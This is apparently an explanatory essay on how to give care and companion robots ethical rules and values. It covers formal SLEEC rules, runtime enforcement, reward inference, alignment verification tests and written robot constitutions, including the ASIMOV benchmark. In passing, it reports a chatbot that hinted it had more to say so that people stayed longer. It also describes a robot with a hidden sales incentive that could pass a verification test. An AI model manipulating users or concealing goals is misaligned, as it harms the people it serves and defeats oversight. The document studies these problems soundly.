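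Troquard and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set of SLEEC rules implies a given obligation is coNP-complete. So no known method is fast for every possible set, although a handful of rules for a care robot shouldn't be difficult to check.

A more serious limit is that the team has to supply the purposes and the dangers. LEGOS could detect the problem with the unconscious woman because the robot's purpose included helping her. For the conscious woman, one team might enter "she refuses, and an hour later nobody has called" as the danger the rules must prevent. Another might enter "she clearly refuses, and the robot calls anyway two minutes later". R3' permits both, so the tool should report in each case that the rules are insufficient. The first team would then change them to require a call, and the second to forbid it.

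### Checking a design before building it

Once the rules are free of faults, the last stage is to check that the robot follows them. Engineers use RoboChart, a diagram language with a precise mathematical meaning, to describe how the robot will behave. A tool then translates the diagrams into tock-CSP and searches for a sequence of events that the design allows but the rules forbid.

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate this with a design whose engineers mistakenly gave the current task priority over an emergency. The tool produced a sequence of events that breaks R3. At mealtime, when the user isn't busy, the robot tells her about lunch. A minute later it sets off to fetch the ingredients, and she falls.

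| Minutes since the fall | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Detects that she is on the floor and goes on fetching |
| 3 | Abandons the fetching |
| 5 | Establishes that she agrees to a call, and calls |

R3 allows four minutes, so the call is too late, although the woman wanted it all along. Ordinary tests could easily miss this, because a robot that is idle when somebody falls responds almost immediately. To catch it, the engineers would have to think of staging a fall while the robot is fetching something, whereas the model checker finds that combination automatically. They can also see from the sequence what to change, since the robot spent the first three minutes fetching ingredients.

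Once a design passes, existing tools can turn the RoboChart model into code, which should preserve what the engineers have proved. Engineers can instead check the code itself. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes a model checker for agents programmed in beliefs, goals and plans, which examines the program that the agent will run. This happens beforehand, so it doesn't slow the robot down. The paper also suggests translating the proved properties into ordinary language, so that people without mathematical training can judge whether those properties match what they asked for.

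These methods can also handle rules that change with the surroundings. *Formal Raising* (2026) mentions work by Ghosh and Smith, who classified a drone's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and used model checking to analyse its behaviour as its environment changed. A home robot needs something similar, because what it may say depends on whether its owner has visitors.

### Enforcing the rules while the robot works

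A proof about a design applies only if the robot still matches the design, and parts of a modern robot may learn or make new plans after it leaves the laboratory. A separate program can instead apply the rules while the robot is running. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built one for a robot that helps patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre to exercise and keep to a diet.

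Their program has three parts. A monitor turns raw readings into the conditions that the rules mention, such as "the room is too warm". An enforcer applies the rules to these conditions to determine what the robot is obliged to do. An executor translates the obligation into tasks, which override whatever the robot had planned. The rest of the robot's software can work in any way. Staff can also upload revised rules without stopping the robot. For example, they could add a clause for a patient who hates encouragement.

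The robot has nine rules, with three for the start of a training session, two for the exercises, two for mealtimes, and two that apply at any time. One of the rules for the start of training covers a patient who wants the door closed for privacy when the room is too warm. The robot has to ask whether it may leave the door open, and if she refuses, it closes the door and alerts a nurse instead of starting the session.

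Four academics who had published on SLEEC rules reviewed the set in interviews, and their comments improved it. They disagreed about why the robot shouldn't share a patient's medical data without her consent. Two thought this protected her autonomy and one thought it simply followed from the law, but this didn't change what the robot should do. People can agree on a rule without agreeing on the value behind it. The interviews didn't include patients or nurses, who might have objected to different things.

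To test the enforcer, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 750 situations by setting the conditions at random, and found that its decisions matched the obligations implied by the rules in every one. The robot received its instruction an average of 76 milliseconds after the conditions changed, and never more than 104 milliseconds after, a delay that a patient would hardly notice. The time needed to evaluate the rules grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. Evaluation took only around 15 milliseconds for sets about the size of the largest published one they considered, which had 39 rules.

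The 750 matches are good evidence that the program applies its rules correctly, but a rule can still be wrong, as the main exercise rule illustrates:

- If the patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after one minute,
- unless she did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case it encourages her,
- unless it has already encouraged her, in which case it asks on its screen how she wants to continue,
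- unless the exercises have caused physical problems, in which case it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

The enforcer uses the same translation as the curtain rule, so an exception counts only if all the earlier ones also apply. The robot alerts the nurse only if the patient has fallen short of her repetitions, has already received encouragement and has a physical problem. If she finishes all ten squats but hurts her knee on the last one, the robot shows her the next exercise under this rule. A random test of that situation would pass, because the expected answer comes from the same reading of the rule.

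De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot wouldn't interrupt a session for a patient who only lacked motivation. They add that the robot's ordinary software, not the rules, should handle severe physical problems. But a nurse who read the rule in English might well assume that the robot always gets help for an injury. Calinescu and colleagues define defeaters differently. In their definition, the outermost exception appears to determine the outcome regardless of the earlier ones, so the robot would alert the nurse about the knee. A team that approves a rule in ordinary words therefore also has to know which formal meaning the software will use.

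The test conditions were also simpler than those in a rehabilitation centre. The researchers supplied the sensor readings artificially and used a small wheeled robot, partly because its limited computing power made the timing test harder. They then demonstrated the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot, but that version didn't yet implement time limits, such as the minute's rest before the next exercise.

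### What the rules leave to judgement

An old objection is that no set of rules can cover everything. Calinescu and colleagues quote Alan Turing on this point and acknowledge that it is hard to decide when a set has enough rules and exceptions. They suggest shared collections of rules for each kind of robot, so that the team building the next care robot starts with the repairs to R3 already made. They also call for formal criteria for when to stop adding exceptions, but those don't exist yet.

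A system that enforces rules can't easily detect that one is missing. De Sanctis and colleagues treat the robot's behavior as acceptable whenever no rule calls for action, provided the set of rules is complete. If nobody has written a rule about a patient crying, for example, the enforcer does nothing when she cries, just as it does nothing when all is well. A defender of rules could reply that any robot will meet situations its makers didn't foresee, and that explicit rules at least let them find what was missing afterwards and correct it in every robot they have sold.

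A more difficult objection is that the terms in the rules can be hard to apply. R3' treats humanAssents as either true or false, but a woman on the floor may say "I don't want to be any trouble", "Not yet" or "Ask my sister". Someone has to decide how the robot classifies each answer, and that decision raises much of the disagreement about overriding a refusal again. The measure userResponsive has similar problems. A man asleep on the carpet with headphones on doesn't respond, so R3' requires a call for emergency support within four minutes.

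R3' also has no measure of competence. If the woman has hit her head and is badly confused but still says no, she is responsive and hasn't agreed, so the robot must not call during the first minute and need not call after that. Both sides in the argument about refusals would probably want it to get help for her. The omission is serious in a robot for people with cognitive impairments, even mild ones. The team could add a measure called userLucid and use the tools to check the new rule for conflicts, but they would still have to work out how the robot should recognize lucidity.

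Dennis and Fisher identified this gap in 2018. They found that most systems for ethical reasoning either used very simple methods to turn evidence into logical terms or had somebody supply the terms directly, and they called this step "particularly under-explored". They proposed that separate modules each assess one matter, such as safety or privacy, by whatever method suits it, and that a rule-based program use their reports to decide what to do. Engineers could then prove things about the deciding program, although those proofs would not cover errors in the modules' reports. The difficult judgement would at least be made in identifiable modules, which people could test separately.

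Calinescu and colleagues accept much of the objection. The unsolved problems they list include linking abstract terms to the robot's signals and handling the difference in timescales. A person's consent may last for days or weeks, while a robot updates its readings many times a second. If the woman said on Monday that the robot could always ring her sister, the team has to decide how long that permission lasts.

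Some of what the robot needs to know will differ from one owner to the next. Dennis and Fisher suggest, for example, that a support robot for a man who smokes at home might make sure he knows the risks and, if he does, let him smoke. The designers can write that rule in advance, but the robot has to find out from him what he knows and how much he minds being asked. Calinescu and colleagues likewise expect some personal and cultural preferences to remain unknown until the robot is in use. They want future robots to adjust their rules to what they learn from the people around them while keeping the guarantees that engineers proved beforehand, and they describe this as an open problem.

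## Learning values from people and testing what was learned

Most people can tell when a friend has behaved badly, but few could write down the rule he broke. Suppose Edith, the retired woman with the companion robot, hears her neighbour ring the bell while the robot is telling a story. If the robot carries on, she knows at once that it should have stopped, although neither she nor the design team had ever thought about doorbells. Supporters of learned values therefore think a robot should infer what its owner values from her choices, her corrections and people's judgments of particular cases.

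Learning can also fill some of the gaps that written rules leave. A rule about doorbells doesn't cover a neighbour who waves through the window, but a robot that has learned how much Edith likes seeing people can work out that it should stop talking then too. But nobody wrote the learned values down, so the team can't check them by reading, as a nurse can with a SLEEC rule.

### Working back from choices to values

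The usual method is *reward inference*. A program assumes that a person's choices roughly follow a reward function, a numerical score of outcomes, and looks for the function that best explains what she chose. In simple versions the score is a weighted sum. If Edith cared about only two things, it might look like this:

score = w₁ × hours with other people + w₂ × hours with the robot

People don't always pick the option they value most, so the model makes their choices a matter of probability. The probability of an option rises with the exponential of its score:

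P(option) = exp(β × its score) ÷ the sum of exp(β × score) over all the options

The number β describes how consistent the person is. When β is zero, she chooses at random, and the higher β is, the more reliably she chooses the option with the higher score.

Suppose Edith can spend an hour with her neighbour or with the robot, and β is 1. If her weights are 2 for other people and 1 for the robot, the model gives a 73% chance that she goes next door. If they are 1 and 3, the chance is 12%. A program that starts by treating the two sets of weights as equally likely can update its estimate after each choice. After Edith goes next door once, the probability of the first set rises to 86%, and after a second visit it rises to 97%. If she then makes an untypical choice and spends an hour with the robot, it drops only to 92%.

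The same reasoning works for other kinds of evidence. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) mentions earlier research that used task demonstrations, an operator's control signals and people's stated preferences between two options. It adds another kind of evidence, the objective that a designer writes down.

### Treating "be her friend" as a clue

A designer who writes an objective usually has particular situations in mind. The objective probably produces good behaviour there, or she would have written a different one, but it may be badly wrong elsewhere. *Inverse reward design* treats the stated objective as evidence of what she wanted. It assumes that the probability of her stating a given objective rises with

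exp(β × the true value of the behaviour it produces in the situations she had in mind)

and works backwards from there. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) puts the assumption in words: the stated objective gives the robot a reason to behave approximately as the designer wanted in the training setting. If two possible goals would have led to the same behaviour in that setting, her choice of words can't show which one she meant.

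Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in Lavaland, a simulated grid. In one version, the designer gives a robot +1 for reaching a target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgets that lava might exist. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, so an objective that heavily penalizes lava would produce the same route as one that ignores it. The test maps are 5% lava, and a robot that follows the stated objective literally may drive through it. The researchers' robot considered many objectives that would have fitted the training map and chose the route whose lowest score across them was highest. It entered lava in a much smaller share of runs.

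The method worked reliably when the robot had a separate label for each type of ground. It also helped when the robot had only 50 raw sensor readings and no label for lava. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because it could mistake lava for the target before any reasoning about objectives began. A home robot that sorts callers into "family" and "friends" could similarly mistake a con man for a friend.

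A maker's instruction to "be her friend" can serve as the same sort of clue. Suppose the team pictured a woman alone on a long evening. If they wanted the robot to keep her talking, it should start a conversation. It should do the same if they wanted her to have company from any source, because nobody else is there. The instruction fits both goals. When the neighbour rings the bell, the robot should keep talking under the first goal and stop under the second. A robot whose program still gives weight to both has a reason to break off its story and find out what Edith wants.

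The method is harder to apply to words than to numbers, though, because somebody has to list the goals the team might have had and estimate how a team with each goal would have phrased its instruction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method can't be expected to work unless the possibilities include a reasonable approximation of the truth. For example, it can't infer "she wants to be left alone" from the word "friend" if nobody listed that possibility.

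A team can also write a separate objective for each setting, as in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), and have a program look for a single true goal that would explain them all. Edith's team might write "keep her company" for a quiet evening, "stay in the background" for visits and "get help" for falls. This is easier than writing one objective that works everywhere. But the program treats the objectives as independent evidence, and if the same four engineers write all three, they may forget the same thing each time.

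### When an unsure robot should ask

Suppose Edith has had a bad night and her robot has to decide whether to tell her sister. From what it has learned, the robot estimates a 60% chance that Edith would be glad, which is worth 5, and a 40% chance that she would feel betrayed, which is worth −10. Telling the sister therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1, while saying nothing is worth 0. If the robot asks Edith first and tells her sister only if she agrees, the expected value is 0.6 × 5 = 3, or 2 if we subtract 1 for the annoyance of being asked. Asking first is the best option in either case.

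The robot in this example doesn't need separate programming to defer. It defers because Edith has information it lacks, and her answer can change what it should do. Once the robot is nearly certain of her answer, it no longer has that reason to defer. If the chance that she would be glad were 98%, telling the sister straight away would be worth 4.7 and asking first only 3.9. Telling the sister straight away spares Edith a pointless question if the 98% is right, but if the robot got that figure from families much closer than hers, it betrays her by telling the sister without asking.

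Asking can fail for other reasons too. If Edith is so confused that three in ten of her answers are wrong, asking is worth −0.1 and the robot should keep quiet without asking her. If she is unconscious, she can't answer. A yes-or-no question may also leave out the answer she would have given, which is that she wants to tell her sister herself.

A robot that can't ask may plan for the worst case, as the one in Lavaland did. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this makes it avoid good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would steer round a giant pot of gold. If Edith's robot planned this way, it would never tell her sister anything, even at 98% confidence, because the worst case is always betrayal. The researchers expect asking the designer follow-up questions to be a better remedy.

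A less obvious difficulty with worst-case planning, explained in their appendix, is that the robot has to compare each action with a reference point, and the choice of reference point can decide the result. In the case of the woman on the floor who has refused help, a robot that compares every action with not calling will call only if calling is better under every goal it considers possible. A robot that compares every action with calling will call unless not calling is better under every one of those goals. Two robots could therefore learn the same things about her and do opposite things. In Lavaland, the best reference point was the robot's typical behaviour in training, which the researchers attributed to the similarity between the training and test maps. Typical behaviour may be a worse reference point for a fall, which has little in common with an ordinary week.

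### A principle learned from judged cases

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, had experts judge cases instead of inferring values from people's choices. They started from *prima facie duties*, each of which is binding unless another duty overrides it. Philosophers who defend this account of duty have not given a general principle for deciding which duty takes precedence, but they hold that the answer is often obvious in a particular case. The Andersons wanted a program to find a principle that fits those answers.

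The main example in Anderson and Anderson's *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* is a patient who refuses his medicine. The robot can notify an overseer, such as a nurse, or leave him alone. Each action has a whole number for each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it.

| Action | Preventing harm | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the overseer | +1 | −1 |
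| Leave him alone | −1 | +1 |
| Difference in favour of notifying | +2 | −2 |

Preventing harm matters more in this case, so notifying is right. The program stores the differences (+2, −2) as a correct comparison and the reverse, (−2, +2), as an incorrect one.

The program in *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) learns from such pairs by starting with a principle that accepts every comparison. It then raises the minimum difference required on each duty until the principle accepts no incorrect comparisons. If the principle also stops accepting a correct comparison, the program adds another clause that accepts it.

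Suppose the ethicists add a second case, in which a man refuses a tablet that makes no difference to his health. Notifying would be no better on harm than leaving him alone and two degrees worse on autonomy, so they say the robot should leave him alone. One clause can't fit both cases, but two can. An action is preferable if it is better on harm by at least one degree, or if it is at most one degree worse on harm and at most one degree worse on autonomy.

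The principle that the Andersons published for medication reminders has almost this form, with a third duty to do good. One action is preferable to another if at least one of these lines is true, where each number is the difference in its favour:

- preventing harm ≥ 1
- doing good ≥ 3
- preventing harm ≥ −1, doing good ≥ −3 and respecting autonomy ≥ −1

The first row below is the Andersons' own case, and the others show how the principle would treat different tablets.

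| What the patient refuses | Harm | Good | Autonomy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tablet that prevents harm | +2 | 0 | −2 | Notify |
| A mildly helpful tablet | 0 | +2 | −2 | Leave him alone |
| A very helpful tablet | 0 | +4 | −2 | Notify |
| A tablet with one degree of harm at stake | +1 | 0 | −2 | A tie |

The tie arises because each action counts as preferable to the other under the principle. Notifying passes the first line, and leaving him alone passes the third because it is only one degree worse on harm. The Andersons let the robot choose any of several equally preferable actions, so two patients with this tablet and the same objection could get different treatment. The program stopped refining the principle once it fitted the training cases, and the Andersons describe its judgements about other cases as provisional. An ethicist could break the tie by adding this case to the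 training cases. The principle is short enough to read, so someone can find the gap before it affects a patient.

*Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson) describes a robot that uses the ethical principle to rank its possible actions and takes the highest-ranked one. *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017) gives an example with six actions and seven duties. Reminding the patient scores +1 on honouring commitments, while the other five actions, including recharging and looking for a task, score −1. Notifying scores −2 on autonomy. The robot issues the reminder. The Andersons put an early version on Nao, a small humanoid robot, and believe it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports both simulated and physical versions.

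The Andersons also imagine a day in the life of such a robot. A resident who is busy talking puts off taking a tablet meant to make him more comfortable, and the robot accepts this and continues its rounds. Later, a doctor warns that the resident will soon be in a lot of pain without it. When he ignores a second reminder and the robot's explanation, the robot tells a nurse, because more harm is now at stake.

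To evaluate the program's principles, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and no question had a majority against it. But the program had learned from the cases used in 60% of the questions, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with it every time. Without that ethicist's answers, agreement is 95 of 112, or 85%.

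The ethicists disagreed most over whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind or accept his refusal of treatment. This question is the closest to the case of the woman on the floor. The Andersons think machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree, and they expect few such disagreements in the jobs that robots are likely to do. But the woman's case shows that a companion robot can't always avoid such decisions.

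The judges also had no personal stake in the answers. The program does not require the judges to be ethicists, so a team could ask residents and nurses to judge the same cases and see whether it learns a different principle. In *Case-Based Robotic Architecture with Multiple Underlying Ethical Frameworks for Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Arkin and colleagues doubt that there is one correct theory to learn, and their robot draws on cases from several ethical frameworks.

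Companion robots already on sale have to make similar choices. Berlinger et al. (2026) describe ElliQ, which looks like a desk lamp and can track its user's medicines and notify a caregiver if the user isn't feeling well.

### Testing a robot with a few questions

Learned values rarely take the form of a readable principle. Many learning methods produce thousands of numbers, or only behaviour with no stated values. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024), a dissertation on mobile robots, makes this point about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns a person's reward function while working with her. In theory the robot's values eventually converge on hers, but the method includes no way to check whether they have.

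Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, propose something like a driving test, a short set of questions that a person could put to any robot. They define alignment by results. A robot is aligned to within ε if, in every situation,

the best score achievable − the score the robot achieves ≤ ε

where the person's own reward function supplies both scores. If ε is zero, the alignment is exact. The robot doesn't need the same numbers as the person. One with weights of 20 and 10 would make the same choices as one with 2 and 1.

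Suppose Edith's weights are 2 for an hour with other people and 1 for an hour with the robot, and the tester has two questions.

- Question A: one hour with a neighbour, or one with the robot?
- Question B: one hour with a neighbour, or three with the robot?

| Weights (others, robot) | Answer to A | Answer to B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edith (2, 1) | Neighbour | Robot | – |
| Robot (1, 3) | Robot | Robot | Fails A |
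| Robot (4, 1) | Neighbour | Neighbour | Fails B |
| Robot (5, 2) | Neighbour | Robot | Passes |

The robot that overvalues its own company fails question A, but the one with weights (4, 1) passes because it agrees that an hour with the neighbour is better. That robot fails question B because it values the hour so highly that it would give up three hours of its own company for it, which Edith would not.

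Each answer rules out every set of weights on one side of a line. Passing A requires w₁ > w₂, and passing B requires w₁ < 3w₂, so a robot that passes both tests values an hour with others between one and three times as much as an hour with itself. Asking it to choose between two hours with the neighbour and one with the robot would add nothing, because every robot that passes A and B already gives the right answer. Brown and colleagues use a program that generates such inequalities from the person's reward function and discards the redundant ones.

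The robot with weights (5, 2) passes the test even though its weights aren't proportional to Edith's. Edith would choose nine hours with the robot over four with the neighbour, because they score 9 and 8 by her weights. By the robot's weights they score 18 and 20, so it would choose the neighbour. This difference matters only if the choice comes up in Edith's life, in which case the test needs another question. Exact alignment therefore holds for a particular environment, which the tester has to describe correctly.

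Brown and colleagues prove that a test of this kind can establish exact alignment under two main assumptions. The robot must choose rationally according to some reward function, and that function must be a weighted sum of the same features the person uses. They also prove that two test environments are enough to check approximate alignment across an infinite family of environments with the same states and reward. But the tester would have to build those two environments specially and find out everything the robot would do in them, which would be very hard with a robot in a flat.

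The assumption about shared features is the weaker one for a companion robot. Suppose a robot has Edith's weights but also gives 10 for every purchase she makes through it. It would pass, because Questions A and B don't mention shopping. Brown and colleagues respond that researchers have developed ways for robots to notice when their features can't explain what a person does, and to ask about what is missing. These methods may help a robot understand Edith, but they are less useful to a tester who doesn't know that the robot's maker cares about sales. The Andersons also object to weighted sums, because they had earlier proved that fixed weights can't capture how duties interact. Brown and colleagues allow each feature to be as complicated as necessary, which partly answers this objection, but somebody then has to find the right features.

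The guarantee also does not hold if the tester can only observe the robot's actions. A robot that chooses at random between two actions has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten questions right. More questions lower that chance, but never to zero, so no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment, as Brown and colleagues prove. They tried several ways of choosing the most informative situations to observe, and each occasionally passed a misaligned robot.

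In simulated grids, asking about preferences identified the misaligned robots every time. In a driving simulator, the tester had no reward function, and the program built the test from answers about which of two manoeuvres was better. With a simulated person answering, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them needed only six of the 100 questions asked. In a first pilot with real people's preferences, the test was 72% accurate, even though the driving task involves far fewer things to care about than friendship does.

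The navigation dissertation tests a robot's behaviour directly by comparing its path through unfamiliar simulated places with the path a person demonstrated. The measure is the Hausdorff distance, roughly the largest gap between the two paths. The learned paths stayed close to the human ones. A nursing home could test a guide robot this way without knowing its reward function. But if the comparison covers only positions, a robot that followed the right path too fast would still pass.

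### Choices made from habit or under pressure

All of these methods depend on the evidence people supply. In *Values in Social Robots*, Abbo and Belpaeme describe a host who tells a guest, "You can remove your shoes if you want." Some guests are happy to, while others feel uncomfortable but do it anyway. A robot would see both groups take off their shoes. Abbo and Belpaeme define values as a preference over states of the world, and a program that infers such preferences from behaviour would wrongly infer that the uncomfortable guests like having their shoes off.

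Edith might spend eight afternoons out of ten at home although she would rather be next door. Her son complains when she goes out in the cold, and after a month of staying in she no longer thinks of going. Using the model of choice with β at 1, the robot would estimate that she values an hour with it 1.4 more than an hour with her neighbour, when she may actually value it 1 less. The model treats mistakes as random, so they should cancel out over time. But her son's complaints always push her towards staying at home, so another month of data would make the robot more confident in its wrong estimate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of designers has the same weakness, because designers' mistakes may also be systematic.

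A robot can also pressure people into the choices it learns from. When De Freitas and colleagues had a chatbot answer goodbyes by hinting that it had more to say, people stayed longer but didn't enjoy the conversation more. A reward function learned from their choices would wrongly count the delay as something they liked. A verification test built from the same choices would miss the error because it would compare the robot with that wrong reward function.

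Supporters of learning can reply that interviews and written rules have the same problem, since Edith might also tell an interviewer what her son wants to hear. They can also improve the evidence the robot learns from. The robot could ask her on a Sunday how she would have liked to spend the week, when nobody is at the door and her son isn't on the phone. The model could include her son's complaints as a separate influence on her choices, provided the robot knows about them. If her judgements and her choices conflict, the robot has a reason to ask her before it relies on either. The conflict alone still doesn't show which is the better guide, because people sometimes say they want to go out more but are content at home.

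Learning values remains a research problem for social robots. Abbo and Belpaeme list it among the main challenges of their project and plan to start by having a large language model describe a user's values in writing. Edith could read a sentence such as "prefers quiet afternoons at home" and cross it out. But Abbo and Belpaeme warn that language models don't reason in a transparent or verifiable way, so the robot might not act on her correction. They are considering a formal model of values as an alternative.

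## Giving the robot a written constitution

Crossing out a sentence in a robot's written list of what Edith values would help her only if it changed the robot's behavior. A *robot constitution* makes such sentences part of the robot's instructions. It is a set of rules in ordinary language, such as "don't mention her health in front of visitors", that the AI model directing the robot receives with every request. Editing the text changes the rules.

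Engineers can now use a *vision-language model*, an AI model that takes images and text and produces text, as a robot's high-level planner. The model can apply an English rule without anyone first translating the rule into logic. Not long ago this looked impossible. The roboticist Daniel Wilson objected that Asimov's laws "are in English" and asked, "How the heck do you program that?" (quoted in Singer, 2009, *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*).

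### What ordinary language makes possible

The care robot's SLEEC rules could treat "Ask my sister" only as assent or the lack of it, but a language model can work out that the woman on the floor wants the robot to call her sister. It can also apply a rule to cases the rule's writer never considered. For example, the rule about visitors plausibly covers a friend listening on speakerphone.

The woman, her daughter and a regulator can all read the constitution and object to it, which they couldn't do with thousands of learned numbers. They can also adapt it to where the robot works. Sermanet and colleagues point out that a factory may want its robots to freeze when people are near, while a hospital may need them to keep working. They also argue that one text can hold different models to the same standard, including small, fast models that may know less about safety.

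### From a prompt to a refusal

The method comes from chatbot developers, who had used lists of principles to make a model criticize and revise its own answers. In 2024, Google DeepMind applied it to robots in a system called AutoRT. Its engineers wrote a constitution by hand, with rules about safety and what the robot's body could do, and the language model directing the robot checked its own plans against those rules. Sermanet and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, thought a handwritten list would miss too many rare dangers.

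In the 2025 version, the software puts the constitution at the start of the prompt. It then adds a camera image, a description of the situation, a proposed instruction and the question of whether the instruction violates the constitution. The model outputs true or false, a reason, the relevant rule and a proposed fix. In one example, a robot chef with a customer waiting is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The model classifies this as a violation, cites a rule about fire hazards and proposes turning off the stove first.

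The researchers also tried the check on live video. A person asked the model to use the tool on the left on whatever was on the chopping board. When the tool was a knife and the board held a banana, the model put the chance of a violation at 0%, but when a hand replaced the banana, it put the chance at 92% and suggested taking the hand away.

### Generating rules and amending them

To find dangers that people might not think of, Sermanet and colleagues started with pictures of ordinary homes and offices, taken by cameras on robots and on people's heads. A vision-language model proposed a change that would make each scene riskier, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the new picture. The vision-language model then generated several situations for the picture, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each, and wrote rules against the bad ones. The situation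 matters because a demolition robot may have a good reason to pick up a chainsaw, while a robot butler clearing the table does not.

They also used reports of 338,265 injuries that American hospitals treated in 2023. For each report, such as one about a person cutting a finger while cleaning kitchen tongs, a model described the moment before the accident and listed actions that would make it more or less likely. The same process can produce rules, but the robot constitutions that the researchers tested contained only rules from the pictures. Some of these constitutions still improved answers to questions based on the injury reports. With six of the rules, answers from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched people's judgments on 94.7% of those questions, compared with 89.7% without a constitution. People had labelled only 163 answers in this part of the test, so the gain amounts to about eight answers.

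A program then combined the rules, adding each one only if it was new and did not conflict ethically with those already included. In the next step, *automatic amendment*, a language model generated a counterfactual case in which following a rule would go wrong, rewrote the rule to handle it, and repeated the process until it found no more cases. For example, Asimov's ban on injuring people could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the model added that the robot should minimize harm. This fixes the surgery case, but minimizing harm is also the objective that led the harm-only robot to keep a woman indoors.

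### How well the constitutions matched people's judgements

Sermanet and colleagues released their questions as the ASIMOV benchmark, which has three parts. One pairs images with instructions, one uses situations from the injury reports, and one consists of dilemmas, some from science fiction and some from the counterfactual cases. The benchmark has 2.9 million instructions, but nearly all are for training models or generating constitutions. The validation set has 2,273 instructions, and people supplied 1,140 labels. Only 35 of those labels are for the dilemmas generated from counterfactual cases, the part that most resembles a refusal of help after a fall.

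The score is the share of yes-or-no answers that match the human labels. Many questions are easy. In one, a 68-year-old woman wants something from a high shelf, and the model has to judge an instruction to stand on the very edge of a chair.

Each constitution took the test twice. The second time, the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its constitution strictly. A rule such as "do not leave the fenced area" should survive this, because applying it doesn't require a view about what is good. The researchers compared 339 constitutions, including these:

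| Constitution | Characters | Normal test | Good and bad reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Nine principles from the AI company Anthropic | 559 | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| Two lines called "Good Person", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from images | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
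| The same 32 rules, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

A generated constitution had the best average, 84.3%, well above any handwritten one in the table. But most of its advantage comes from the reversed test. In the normal test, it beat Anthropic's nine principles by only 1.3 points and no constitution by 4.1. With about a thousand labels, chance alone could move a score by roughly two points, and the best of 339 scores is probably slightly inflated by chance. The comparison with no constitution is also uneven, because without one the model had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, which is a vaguer question than whether it broke a rule.

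Amendment raised the score for the 32 rules derived from images from 68.7% to 80.6%. Before amendment, the model did worse on the normal test with these rules than with none. But ten rounds of amendment lowered the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

Short constitutions did very well in the normal test. Even "Do no harm", which gives almost no guidance, scored 86.3%, so most of the judgement must have come from the model itself. The reversed test supports this, since the "Good Person" constitution lost 27.5 points and the one with 128 rules lost 6.8. A longer text therefore depends less on the model's own values. But the best constitution is about as long as a short novel, so an owner is unlikely to read it. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that it would also slow the robot down, and they suggest medium-length constitutions as a compromise.

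### A constitution for the woman's robot

Suppose the maker of a robot sold as a friend and protector writes a constitution with one clause for each role:

1. Be a good friend to her. Respect her wishes and keep her confidences.
2. Protect her. If she is in serious danger, get help.

The woman falls and tells the robot not to call anyone. She can't get up, but she seems lucid and has no obvious injury. Two models could follow both clauses faithfully and still act differently.

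| Words in the constitution | A reading that leads to silence | A reading that leads to a call |
|---|---|---|
| "her wishes" | What she is asking for now | Also what she said last month, when she asked never to be left lying on the floor |
| "serious danger" | Signs of a serious injury, and she has none | Any fall after which a woman of her age can't get up |
| "get help" | Offer to bring her the phone | Ring for an ambulance |

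A model with the first reading doesn't classify her as being in serious danger, so it stays silent and breaks neither clause. A model with the second reading calls an ambulance. This follows the second clause, and the model can cite her earlier request to show that it also follows the first. If the robot checks its decision against the constitution, each model will probably approve its own choice. A software update that replaces one model with the other could therefore change what happens to her, even if the constitution stays the same.

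The maker might add that the second clause takes priority. Even if models reliably obeyed that instruction, it wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, because the second clause doesn't apply under the first reading.

Automatic amendment would find this case quickly. The model might imagine a woman who knows the risks and refuses, and add "unless she understands the danger and refuses". In the next round, it might imagine that her son is standing over her and telling her to refuse, so it changes "refuses" to "freely refuses". After a third case, in which she becomes confused an hour later, the clause might read:

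2\. Protect her. If she is in serious danger, get help, unless she understands the danger, freely refuses and remains lucid.

The amended version is better than the original. A team could describe fifty falls to the model and test whether it detects confusion or pressure from a relative. But the first amendment also decided the main dispute in favour of the woman's refusal. Another model could have added "even if she refuses" in the same round, which would have handled the imagined case just as well. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review every constitution before a robot uses it. In this example, that review would be the only chance for the woman or her daughter to notice that a model had made the choice for them.

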